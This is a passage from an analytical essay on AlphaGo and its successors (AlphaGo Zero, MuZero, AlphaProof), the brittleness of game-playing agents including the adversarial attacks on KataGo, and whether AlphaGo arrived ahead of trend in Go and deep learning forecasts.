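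That was true of the free programs but not of the commercial ones. In DeepMind's tournament, the human-trained network without search won only 8% of its games against Crazy Stone. The self-play version beat the human-trained one slightly more than 80% of the time, which suggests a rating of around 1,760, below Crazy Stone's 1,929. The paper also reports that AlphaGo beat all other programs "without rollouts". That version still searched the tree and left out only the simulated games played to the end, though the phrase is easy to misread as "without search".

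The networks also made the search more selective. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in its match with Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, because the policy network picked out the moves worth considering. Human players choose which sequences of moves to consider in a broadly similar way.

Several commenters compared AlphaGo with people. Human professionals also learn by studying experts' games, and one commenter remarked that in Japan and China even fans follow games in the newspapers. The commenter who saw the result as a sign that general AI was near added that people also combine slow and fast kinds of thinking. On this account, the cortex builds up intuition over years, as AlphaGo's networks did in training, while other regions help plan ahead during a game, as the tree search does. Planning programs had been strong for decades, so the commenter thought slow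 learning had been the missing part.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thought AlphaGo had cheated by studying human games, but it does less to show whether the method would work elsewhere. A person planning a journey or a negotiation also looks ahead, but relies on their own rough model of how the world will respond. In 2016, AlphaGo could not build such a model, and did not need to because it had a perfect simulator of Go.

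### What AlphaGo Zero removed

In October 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, which describes AlphaGo Zero, a version trained without human games. It started from random play, and its only input was the positions of the stones, now and over the last few moves, with no hand-designed features. A single network replaced the separate policy and value networks, and the program no longer used rollouts.

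AlphaGo Zero kept the tree search and the exact rules. The team listed the knowledge that remained: which moves are legal, what position each move produces, how to score a finished game, that the board is a grid, and that rotating or reflecting it changes nothing.

The search also took on a new role in training. In the first AlphaGo, it had only improved the play of finished networks. In AlphaGo Zero, the program searched before every move of self-play, and the network then learned to imitate the search. Training reduced the quantity

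$$l = (z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log p(a) \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

for each position. The first term is the error in v, the network's prediction of the winner, when the actual result was z. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities p match π (pi), the share of its attention that the search gave to each move. The last discourages large weights. Since looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network would pick at a glance, the network improves by copying it. The better network then makes the next search better.

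This also reduces much of the credit problem, because the network gets a recommended set of moves at every turn instead of a single result for the whole game. The notes to a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode, in which Eric Jang rebuilds AlphaGo with current tools, contrast this with reinforcement learning in language models. A model may generate more than 100,000 pieces of text before its answer is marked right or wrong, and simple methods must then determine which pieces helped. AlphaGo's original self-play stage used a simple method of that kind. Skeptics thought it worked well enough because Go games are short, but close relatives of it now train language models on much longer sequences.

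| | First run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | About 3 days | About 40 days |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Opponent in the final test | The version that beat Lee Sedol | AlphaGo Master |
| Result | 100–0 | 89–11 |

AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. It used nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero but began training on human games and kept hand-designed features.

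AlphaGo Zero's three-day training time is a little misleading because many games ran in parallel. Each search in training took about 0.4 seconds, so at 200 moves per game, playing 4.9 million games one after another would take about twelve years. DeepMind must have run something like 1,500 games at once. The often-quoted figure of four chips refers to the machine AlphaGo Zero used to play its matches, not the hardware used for training. The training games would have involved about 1.6 trillion simulations, all using the exact rules of Go.

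The results settle part of the argument over human games in the optimists' favour. One commenter in 2016 had expected self-play to keep improving the program even if the collection of expert games stayed fixed, and Go programs turned out not to need the collection at all. The team also trained the same network on human games. That version was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day. AlphaGo Zero also came to prefer some corner sequences that professionals had not known. It was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, for which the first AlphaGo had received hand-written help.

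Most of AlphaGo Zero's improvement over the version that beat Lee Sedol came from changes other than dropping the human games. The earlier version was rated 3,739 and AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 after 40 days, but AlphaGo Master, which used human games, was rated 4,858. In a separate test, a newer type of network added about 600 points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more.

Search mattered as much as ever in AlphaGo Zero, adding 2,130 Elo points to the network's rating, more than it had added to the single-machine AlphaGo of 2015. But learning had also improved over those two years. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the full system that had beaten Fan Hui using a large search on 176 GPUs.

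Of the properties on Karpathy's list, AlphaGo Zero had shown that only the records of human play were unnecessary. Yudkowsky accepted in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that Go is "a closed system allowing for self-play", but he replied that people had still needed centuries to learn to play it. Anyone who relied on the difference between Go and the world, he argued, was now assuming that the world contains many facts that are very hard to learn even for a machine that thinks extremely fast. He wanted people to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it. (He was mainly concerned with what the result meant for foom.)

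The comparison between centuries and days does not show what he wanted, though the request was reasonable. Silver and colleagues describe human knowledge of Go as the product of millions of games, and AlphaGo Zero also played millions. It played them in three days only because a computer can speed up practice at Go, which it cannot do for most real-world tasks.

### MuZero and the need for a simulator

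DeepMind's next step was to remove the rules from the search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, the program that EfficientZero later built on. Its learned model of a game has three parts:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad\quad r^k,\, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad\quad p^k,\, v^k = f(s^k)$$

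The function h turns the program's observations, o, into an internal state s, which is a list of numbers. Given a state and a possible action a, the function g produces the next state and the expected reward r. The function f gives move probabilities p and a value v for each state, as AlphaGo Zero's network does for a real board. To look ahead, MuZero applies g repeatedly without running the game.

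MuZero only has to predict rewards, values and the moves its search will select. Its internal states can therefore leave out any detail that doesn't affect these predictions, and they don't have to resemble the board or the screen. The model was trained to predict five steps ahead.

MuZero matched AlphaZero, the version of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and shogi, and slightly surpassed it at Go. Its learned model was also more reliable than one would expect from the way errors accumulate. Ten-second searches worked as well with the model as with the real rules, although MuZero had trained on searches of about a tenth of a second. On 57 Atari games, MuZero set new records for the mean and median score.

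This was the clearest answer yet to the objection about simulators, and it came less than three years after Karpathy's list and four after the LessWrong thread. It has limits, however, since more search helped much less in Atari than in Go. In Atari, the improvement levelled off at around 100 simulations per decision, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate, and MuZero played well even without looking ahead when choosing moves. Search helped more during training. When the team replaced it with DQN's learning method on *Ms. Pac-Man*, the program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

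MuZero's model also predicts a single next state for each action, so it cannot represent chance, and Schrittwieser and colleagues say that their method does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker. The LessWrong commenter had doubted that AlphaGo's techniques could handle either feature. Programs that plan had already beaten leading poker professionals by 2017, so hidden information does not rule out planning, but those programs used a different kind of search and knew the rules. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) lists a successor to MuZero for environments with random events.

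MuZero still needed a simulated world where it could practise at length. Its record Atari scores took 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play. A more sample-efficient version used 200 million frames, the same as DQN, and reached a median of 731% of the human tester's score. Even that much trial and error would be impossible with a robot or in a hospital. A program can now look ahead without being given a perfect simulator, but the programs that showed this learned their models by practising in one.

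### Theorem proving

One LessWrong commenter predicted more specifically that AlphaGo's approach should work for any planning task that suits tree search, given enough computing power and enough data to train the networks. The commenter thought that automated theorem proving would be a good candidate, except that "we lack this kind of data entirely", and said the same of writing provably correct code, which is nearly the same problem. The prediction is a useful test because the commenter identified missing training data as the obstacle.

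*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind theorem-proving system modelled on AlphaZero. It works in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A position consists of what the system has established so far and what it still has to prove, and a move is a line of Lean that carries out a step. Each step loses the system one point, so shorter proofs score higher. A network proposes steps and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be, and a tree search uses both to decide which steps to explore.

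Mathematics has no opponent, however, so AlphaProof could not generate practice problems just by playing against itself, and people had written far too few in Lean. DeepMind therefore trained a language model to translate ordinary mathematical problems into Lean, and it produced some 80 million Lean statements from about 1 million problems. Many translations changed the meaning of the original, but that did little harm, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove any statement and Lean would check the result.

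Like the original AlphaGo, and unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaProof learned from human work before it began reinforcement learning. Its network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written. The main stage of reinforcement learning then used about 80,000 chip-days.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry program had together solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal, though this took days of computing and contestants have only hours.

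Hubert and colleagues also measured what search and learning each contributed after the main training was over. Increasing the search 360-fold, from two minutes on one chip to twelve hours, raised the share of problems solved by more than ten percentage points on two sets of hard problems. Training the system on variations of the problem it had failed to solve added another 15 points but used far more computing. The final network, using 300 simulations, achieved results that the network from earlier in training had not reached with any amount of search the team tried.

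The commenter was right that theorem proving suited the method and that data was the obstacle, but language models later removed that obstacle by generating the data. AlphaProof extends AlphaGo's approach to a field with no opponent and no fixed list of moves, but not to noisy or partly hidden environments, because Lean is itself a perfect simulator. The same step always has the same effect, the system has all the relevant information, and Lean's proof checking is never wrong.

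## How brittle were the agents, and what followed from it?

A program trained in a simulator learns only from what the simulator produces. DQN never saw *Breakout* with the paddle in a different row, and AlphaGo practised mostly against versions of itself. Some skeptics suspected that such programs were brittle, meaning that a small change could destroy much of their skill. By mid-2017, researchers had seen agents fail when the task or the picture on the screen changed, and when an opponent played unusually.

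### Jerky paddles

In a blog post of January 2017, Constantin discussed videos of trained programs playing *Breakout* and *Pong*. The programs won, but they moved their paddles in an erratic, jerky way. She concluded that they had not learned the law of reflection, by which a ball leaves a wall at the same angle at which it arrived. A player who knew the law would move the paddle to where the ball was going to land. Yet the *Breakout* program had learned to tunnel behind the bricks. Constantin called this "creative" learning but not "conceptual" learning, a distinction close to the one she drew a month later between percepts and concepts. She thought AlphaGo's unusual moves fitted the same pattern.

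She also wrote that the jerky movements could not be optimal even in principle. That would be true if moving lowered the score, but *Breakout* awards points only for breaking bricks. While the ball is travelling upwards, the paddle can move away and still return in time, so the true values of moving left, moving right and staying still are almost equal. Tiny errors in DQN's estimates of those values therefore determine which it chooses. In its 2015 tests, DeepMind also made DQN choose at random 5% of the time, or about once every 1.3 seconds. Under these conditions, even a program that could predict the landing point perfectly might move jerkily.

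Yudkowsky had made a similar point about AlphaGo, which chose moves to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so a narrow lead was no sign of weak play. Likewise, wasted movement is poor evidence of missing knowledge unless the reward penalises waste. A better test of Constantin's idea would be to change the game's layout so that old habits fail but the law of reflection still holds.

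### Moving the paddle

Kansky, Silver and colleagues at Vicarious, a Californian AI company, published a test of this kind in *Schema Networks* in June 2017. They trained A3C, a DeepMind learning method, on their standard version of *Breakout*, then tested it without further training on versions with the same physics but a different layout. In one, they moved the paddle up by a few pixels.

Their own program, the Schema Network, learned rules of cause and effect. It received a list of objects and their parts instead of an image. A rule might be that if the ball is next to a brick and moving towards it, the brick will disappear and the player will score. The program added rules one at a time, keeping those that made no false predictions in the training data. To play, it looked for a reward it could reach and worked backwards to the actions that would produce it. Its rules described objects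 relative to their neighbours, so they still applied when the paddle moved.

| Version of *Breakout* | A3C, image only | A3C, image and object data | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle moved up | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Bricks that reappear elsewhere | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

These are average game scores. Kansky and colleagues concluded that A3C had not learned that its actions control the paddle and that the paddle controls the ball.

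The comparison arguably favoured their method. They trained A3C on only 200,000 frames, whereas its usual training on Atari ran to hundreds of millions. They reported no score for A3C on the standard version in this comparison, so the table does not show how much skill it lost when the paddle moved. They gave A3C the object data as 34 extra image layers, but only the Schema Network was designed for such data. The games also had no randomness, which suited the Schema Network because it learned exact rules.

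Kansky and colleagues made some allowances for A3C. The Schema Network trained on half as many frames, in a smaller version of the game, and they averaged all five of its training runs but only the best two of A3C's. The experiment is decent evidence that A3C did not transfer its skill, but poor evidence about how large the loss would be after full training. It also can't show that such networks are unable to learn the general rule, because the paddle was always in the same row during training, so A3C had no reason to learn how to play with it in a different row.

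### Changing the picture

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, left the games alone and altered the images that reached the network. They trained agents on four Atari games with DQN, A3C and a third method called TRPO, then changed each image by

$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, θ is the network's weights, and y is the set of scores the network gives the possible actions. J is small when the top-scoring action is far ahead of the others. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the effect on J of brightening each pixel, and "sign" keeps only the direction of that effect. The attack therefore brightens or darkens every pixel by the same small amount, ε, whichever reduces the top action's lead.

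In many cases, changing each brightness value by 0.001 (ε) on a scale from 0 to 1 cut the agent's score by half or more. DQN was generally the most vulnerable. Such small changes matter because the input contains 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers and the attack pushes all of them in a harmful direction. The total change is 28,224 × 0.001, or about 28, the same as turning 28 pixels from black to white.

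Huang and colleagues also tried concentrating the change in a few pixels, which hurt the agents' performance even more. In one *Pong* example, the most harmful change added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed.

An ordinary image file has 256 levels of brightness, about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so rounding would erase the faintest change, 0.001, unless the attacker altered the numbers inside the computer. But attackers would not always need access to the agent's own network. Changes calculated from a different network trained on the same game often worked, though usually less well.

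Kos (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, found that deliberately crafted changes to an agent's input were about ten times as effective as random noise. Image classifiers had the same weakness, so it was not specific to reinforcement learning.

### The fourth game

By 13 March 2016, AlphaGo had won its first three games against Lee Sedol. In the fourth, it responded badly to Lee's 78th move, a wedge in the middle of the board. Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, wrote during the game that AlphaGo had made its mistake on move 79, but that its value network's estimate did not drop until around move 87. AlphaGo then played several plainly bad moves and eventually resigned.

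The loss was awkward for Yudkowsky, who had just posted an essay about the match. Professionals had thought they saw AlphaGo making mistakes in the early games. Yudkowsky compared this to believing one could spot an exploitable pattern in share prices by eye. He argued that if AlphaGo's move looked wrong, people should conclude that they had misjudged the position.

After the fourth game, he accepted that the loss had "at least partially invalidated" this reading. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", and that some of the moves that looked stupid really were stupid. He proposed the term "Kasparov Window" for the period when a machine is partly superhuman but has flaws that a person can learn to exploit, and thought this period might be longer than he had assumed. He did not know whether AlphaGo had a fundamental flaw or a surface bug, but expected to find out within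 a few years, once there were several superhuman Go programs to study.

A single game could not settle how brittle the agent was. Lee was one of the best players in the world and had found a very good move, so his win is weaker evidence of brittleness than a win by a poor player would have been.

### Two conclusions from the same failures

Some people took brittleness as a sign that general AI was far away. In a January post that also covered trends in language, speech and vision, Constantin found no empirical evidence that current deep learning algorithms would lead to general AI in the near future. Others saw brittleness as a safety problem. Huang and colleagues warned that somebody might be able to confuse a self-driving car by putting paint on the road.

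In her talk *Artificial Intelligence and the Barrier of Meaning*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist outside the AI-risk circles, argued that human-level AI would need a more human-like understanding of the world, and that even a narrow system would need one to be trustworthy. Her slides include the moved paddle among many examples of unreliable AI.

The two conclusions are compatible because a system doesn't have to be general to do harm. It only has to be used where mistakes matter, and people may well use a brittle system there because it performs well in ordinary tests. They would have to choose between the conclusions only if they thought AI couldn't be dangerous until it was general.

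AI-risk circles, however, worried mainly about very capable systems that pursue the wrong goals, and had studied brittleness less. Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI had not thought in much detail about a superhuman system with bugs, partly because that case would depend on how the system was built.

The conclusion about distance also depends on the assumption that programs become less brittle as they become more capable. Go later provided a good test of this.

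### Beating KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program that learns through self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did. Its strongest version in 2022 was far better than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones.

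The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. A hand-written rule about when to pass stopped the attack completely, so the team trained another adversary against the corrected program.

The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. In Go, a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

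| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 simulations | 97% |
| 1 million simulations | 82% |
| 10 million simulations | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 simulations, and running 10 million simulations took more than an hour per move on good home hardware. Search had been a major source of AlphaGo's strength, but it only partly protected KataGo here.

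The adversary was a terrible Go player and lost to human amateurs. Training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. A Go expert on the team learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games, then won over 90% of the time against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

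### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with rings to start a small share of its practice games. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further, and it won 47% of games against a defended version that used 4,096 simulations.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, in case the convolutional design caused the vulnerability. They then trained new attackers against each program.

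| Defence | New attack | Search per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from set positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from set positions, December 2023 | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from set positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly let the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing.

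The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when KataGo searched eight times as much. Another attacker still won 42% at 65,536 simulations. *Beyond the Board*, by FAR.AI, a non-profit whose researchers worked on both studies, gives a similar figure. The 65% in the first row fell to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 simulations.

In the LessWrong discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one commenter had described two possibilities. KataGo might have almost the right concepts, with a bug or two that extra training could remove, or it might have so many errors that somebody could always find another. The later results fall between the two but closer to the second. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, so KataGo's errors had a common source. But training against some rings did not enable it to handle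 others, although people find the variations about equally easy to defend against.

With the network design ruled out as the main cause, Tseng and colleagues suspected self-play. A program that plays only against equally strong copies of itself may never have to learn to judge a ring. They thought training against many more kinds of attack might eventually work, since defending against any one fixed attack took little compute.

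Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) also found brittleness in self-play agents for poker and other small games, but its attackers could remove some of the agent's legal actions, whereas KataGo's opponents only played legal moves.

KataGo's failures weaken the argument that brittleness shows advanced AI is far off. A program can have a flaw that a beginner could learn to avoid and still be far stronger than any human in normal play, so such a flaw is weak evidence of how capable the program is otherwise. The failures strengthen the argument about safety, because years of excellent results had not revealed the flaw.

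The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, the head start put Shin 18.5 points ahead at the start of the deciding game and gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning. KataGo also had to move within 20 seconds, while Shin had five hours. Shin won that game by playing cautiously for territory. Many in the Go world had thought winning even one game would be a success.

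## Was AlphaGo ahead of the trend?

Other skeptics accepted that AlphaGo was as strong as it looked but doubted that it had come early. If steady progress would have produced a champion-level Go program by about 2016 anyway, AlphaGo's win was close to certain whether general AI was near or far, so it is little evidence that general AI is near. The win could be much stronger evidence if people had not expected it until around 2025.

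A rich company that suddenly takes an interest in Go could surprise everyone whether general AI is near or far, so the surprise alone does not show which is true.

### "At least a decade away"

Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought a program was at least a decade away from beating a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. They cited a survey of game-playing programs from 2000, a review of computer Go from 2002 and a *Wired* article from 2014. But anyone who said in 2000 or 2002 that the feat was at least a decade away was right, so only the *Wired* article could show that AlphaGo was early. According to Brundage, Rémi Coulom, the designer of Crazy Stone, was one person who had made such a prediction in *Wired*.

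A version of the claim also appeared in AI-risk circles. Nick Bostrom, who led the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that Go programs had been improving by about one amateur rank a year. He thought that at that rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. Yudkowsky's remark that AlphaGo had come at least ten years early is consistent with that estimate.

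In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage replied that nobody had rigorously polled experts on Go, and that he and others had publicly disputed Coulom's pessimism well before DeepMind's announcement. In early 2015 he had asked Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling said five years at most. Game AI experts at a gathering around the same time had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

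Brundage also cited Hiroshi Yamashita, who in 2011 extrapolated the trend in Go programs' strength and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was only one year off. But progress then slowed, and Brundage conceded that Yamashita would probably have picked a later date if he had repeated the exercise in early 2015. Brundage complained that the decade claim relied on cherry-picked opinions, but his own examples are also just a handful he happened to know. Together they show that experts disagreed, which refutes the idea that everyone expected a ten-year wait.

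### A bigger team with more computers

Brundage objected mainly to the trend itself. Earlier Go programs had come from small teams with modest computers, so a line through their results predicts what similar teams will do next. He thought people should adjust for hardware, data and effort before calling AlphaGo a leap.

Brundage estimated that DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on Go, compared with one or two at Facebook. DeepMind's team included David Silver and Aja Huang, who already knew a great deal about computer Go, and Brundage thought their knowledge had guided the choice of methods. He would have been more impressed if DeepMind had simply applied DQN to Go and got the same result.

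He suspected that the large collection of human games had helped AlphaGo, and said that learning from self-play alone would be more impressive. AlphaGo Zero learned that way 20 months later, so the adjustment for data turned out to matter least.

The largest adjustment was for hardware. Brundage found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors (CPUs). The largest version of AlphaGo that DeepMind tested used 1,920 CPUs and 280 graphics chips (GPUs). computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* also warns about hardware differences in its own graph. The data run from programs on two-core laptops in November 2014 to AlphaGo's match with Fan Hui less than a year later, which used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs.

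Brundage also pointed out that Go programs had begun to improve quickly before anyone outside DeepMind knew about AlphaGo. Facebook's program had gained two or three amateur ranks in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen, another strong program, had briefly reached a very high amateur rank. Both used neural networks. This makes AlphaGo look less isolated, but two or three ranks in a few months is still several times the usual pace, so neural networks seem to have sped up progress even for small teams.

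### What a doubling bought

DeepMind's paper allows a closer look at the hardware, because the team measured AlphaGo's strength on different numbers of chips. The Elo scale turns a difference in rating, d, into the stronger player's chance of winning:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

The table shows AlphaGo on a single machine with 48 CPUs, thinking for two seconds per move.

| GPUs | Elo rating | Gain from doubling | Wins against the version with half as many GPUs |
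|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,181 | | |
| 2 | 2,738 | 557 | 95% |
| 4 | 2,850 | 112 | 71% |
| 8 | 2,890 | 40 | 57% |

Going from four GPUs to eight added 40 points. By the formula, that gives the eight-GPU version a 56% chance of beating the four-GPU version, close to the 57% that DeepMind observed. Going from one GPU to two added far more, probably because a single GPU could not evaluate positions as fast as the search supplied them.

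Spreading the program over many machines improved it further. The version that played Fan Hui had 22 times as many GPUs and 25 times as many CPUs as the single-machine version, and its rating was 250 points higher, or roughly 55 points per doubling of both GPUs and CPUs.

Brundage noted that differences in hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur strength at its lowest rating in DeepMind's tests to professional strength at its highest. He concluded that human players may span a fairly small part of the range of possible skill. If DeepMind had started the project 10 or 20 years later, the same method might have jumped from amateur to superhuman in one step. On this view, the size of a leap depends partly on when someone spends money on the problem.

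He also wrote that AlphaGo with one GPU would be only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, which understates the gap. Crazy Stone's rating of 1,929 was 252 points lower, so the formula gives AlphaGo about an 81% chance of winning. AlphaGo also had less time per move in these tests than Crazy Stone had when DeepMind rated it.

Before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage extrapolated the relationship between GPUs and Elo to estimate AlphaGo's rating with about five minutes of thinking per move instead of two seconds. He got around 3,500, similar to Lee's rating. Five minutes is 150 times as long as two seconds, or just over seven doublings, so each doubling would have to add about 50 points to raise the rating from 3,140 to 3,500. The last step in DeepMind's tests, from 176 GPUs to 280, had added only about 41 points per doubling. At that rate AlphaGo would reach about 3,440, so the projection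 was plausible but a little generous.

Brundage did not expect DeepMind to rely on thinking time alone, and it didn't. DeepMind's later ratings put the version that beat Lee about 600 points above the one that beat Fan Hui.

### The older trend

Brundage never calculated how far AlphaGo stood above the old trend. The best source for that calculation is Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which MIRI had published three years earlier. Grace collected records of how fast programs had improved at chess, Go, factoring large numbers and other problems, because the speed and smoothness of that progress might indicate how suddenly advanced AI could arrive. Most improvements were small, and together they formed fairly smooth curves over periods of years.

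Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is a free move at the start of the game, and one stone is roughly the difference between adjacent amateur ranks. Progress was sometimes uneven. In a prize challenge that ran until 2000, the head start programs needed against strong young players fell from 17 stones to 13 within a year, and in another stretch programs made no progress for three years.

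Grace estimated that hardware accounted for about half of the progress in Go. Doubling a program's computing power added around 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels, so a program would win about 65% of its games against a copy of itself running on half the hardware. She also found that individuals, pairs or university groups had written most Go programs, which supports Brundage's description of the field.

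Silver and colleagues treat 230 Elo points as about one amateur rank. At her figure of one stone a year, dividing AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone by 230 gives a rough estimate of how many years early AlphaGo was.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years of progress at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine, 1 GPU | 2,181 | 252 | 1 |
| One machine, 8 GPUs | 2,890 | 961 | 4 |
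| Version that beat Fan Hui | 3,140 | 1,211 | 5 |
| Version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 | 1,810 | 8 |

The conversion is crude, because a rank may not be worth the same number of points at every level. But it agrees with another DeepMind test, in which the single-machine AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone a four-stone head start and won 77% of the games.

By this estimate, the win over Fan Hui came about five years ahead of the old trend and the win over Lee about eight. "At least a decade" is too strong for either, but Bostrom's extrapolation to about 2024 was a reasonable reading of the trend, and AlphaGo came well before that date. Before the Lee match, Brundage suggested that AlphaGo might have been only "a few years ahead of schedule", which fits the win over Fan Hui better than the win over Lee.

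Brundage wanted somebody to run Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster as large as AlphaGo's, to see whether hardware could account for AlphaGo's lead. Grace's figures allow a rough estimate of the result. Crazy Stone used 32 CPUs in DeepMind's tests, so moving it to 1,202 would be a little over five doublings. At 100 points per doubling, that would add about 520 points, for a rating of about 2,450. This is still nearly 700 points below the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, and the estimate is optimistic, because the gains shrink as programs get stronger and Go programs had scaled less well across separate machines.

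The estimate leaves out AlphaGo's 176 GPUs. Crazy Stone could not use GPUs, but Facebook's program could. Its largest version had 64, eight times as many as the single-machine AlphaGo, though only 8 CPUs. It held a lower amateur rank than Crazy Stone, and AlphaGo was far above both. More chips clearly explain part of AlphaGo's lead, but DeepMind also had a better program.

The hardware used during a match is also only part of the computing behind AlphaGo. Its networks were trained for four weeks on 50 GPUs, and even the version that played on one GPU benefited from that training. Brundage's comparison of playing hardware therefore understates how much computing went into AlphaGo's strength. This supports his general argument but weakens the specific figures he used for it.

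### Deep learning in other fields

In January 2017, Constantin asked the same question about deep learning as a whole. She gathered published results from several fields, plotted them over time and looked for a jump when deep learning arrived.

| Field | What she found | Did deep learning beat the trend? |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Sharp improvement in 2012 | Yes |
| Speech recognition | Sharp improvement in 2011 | Yes |
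| Go | Gains roughly in line with extra hardware and data | Not clearly |
| Chess | Steady gains, with the best deep learning program at a late-1990s level | No |
| Atari | Fast growth, but nothing earlier to compare | Unclear |
| Translation | Little change in automatic scores, large gains in human ratings | Unclear |
| Other language tasks | Steady gains with or without neural networks | No |

She concluded that in games "you get out what you put in". Each doubling of hardware adds a roughly constant number of Elo points, or fewer. Deep learning mattered because it let researchers use faster chips to get better results on many kinds of problem. She suspected that it worked better on images and sound than on symbols.

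Her verdict on Go is not independent of Brundage's, since she relied on his argument and reproduced his graph. The entry on Atari is also doubtful, because DeepMind had compared DQN with earlier learning methods, and DQN beat them on most games. She attributed a 2008 jump in chess ratings to faster hardware, but Grace had already found that the rating list changed its computers just as a much stronger program took the lead. Two other lists showed a jump at around the same time without a change of hardware, so some of the jump came from software.

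Constantin originally wrote that progress in image recognition was slowing down, but later added a correction at the top of the post. She had measured accuracy, which cannot go above 100%, so gains have to shrink as programs approach that limit. If a program's error rate falls from 16% to 8% and then to 4%, its accuracy rises by eight points and then by four, even though its errors halved both times. On a logarithmic scale of errors, which counts each halving as an equal step, image recognition improved at a roughly steady rate from 2010 to 2016, apart from the jump in 2012.

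The correction removed one of Constantin's signs that progress in deep learning was slowing, but it did not change her finding about trends. Her survey was least useful for predicting progress in language, where she saw no special benefit from deep learning. The general systems of the following decade came from work on language.

### What forecasters expected

Forecasts made before the Lee Sedol match give a more direct measure of surprise. Yudkowsky later recalled that "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee, and that he had not disagreed. He used the match as an example of forecasters failing to foresee a sudden advance.

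A LessWrong commenter looked up the records and reported much higher figures. On 8 March 2016, the day before the first game, forecasters on Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning the match, and those on Metaculus gave it 64%. Both figures had been fairly stable since early February. Brundage had also said 65% before the match, and had given a 90% chance that the final score would be 4–1 or 5–0, whoever won. AlphaGo won 4–1.

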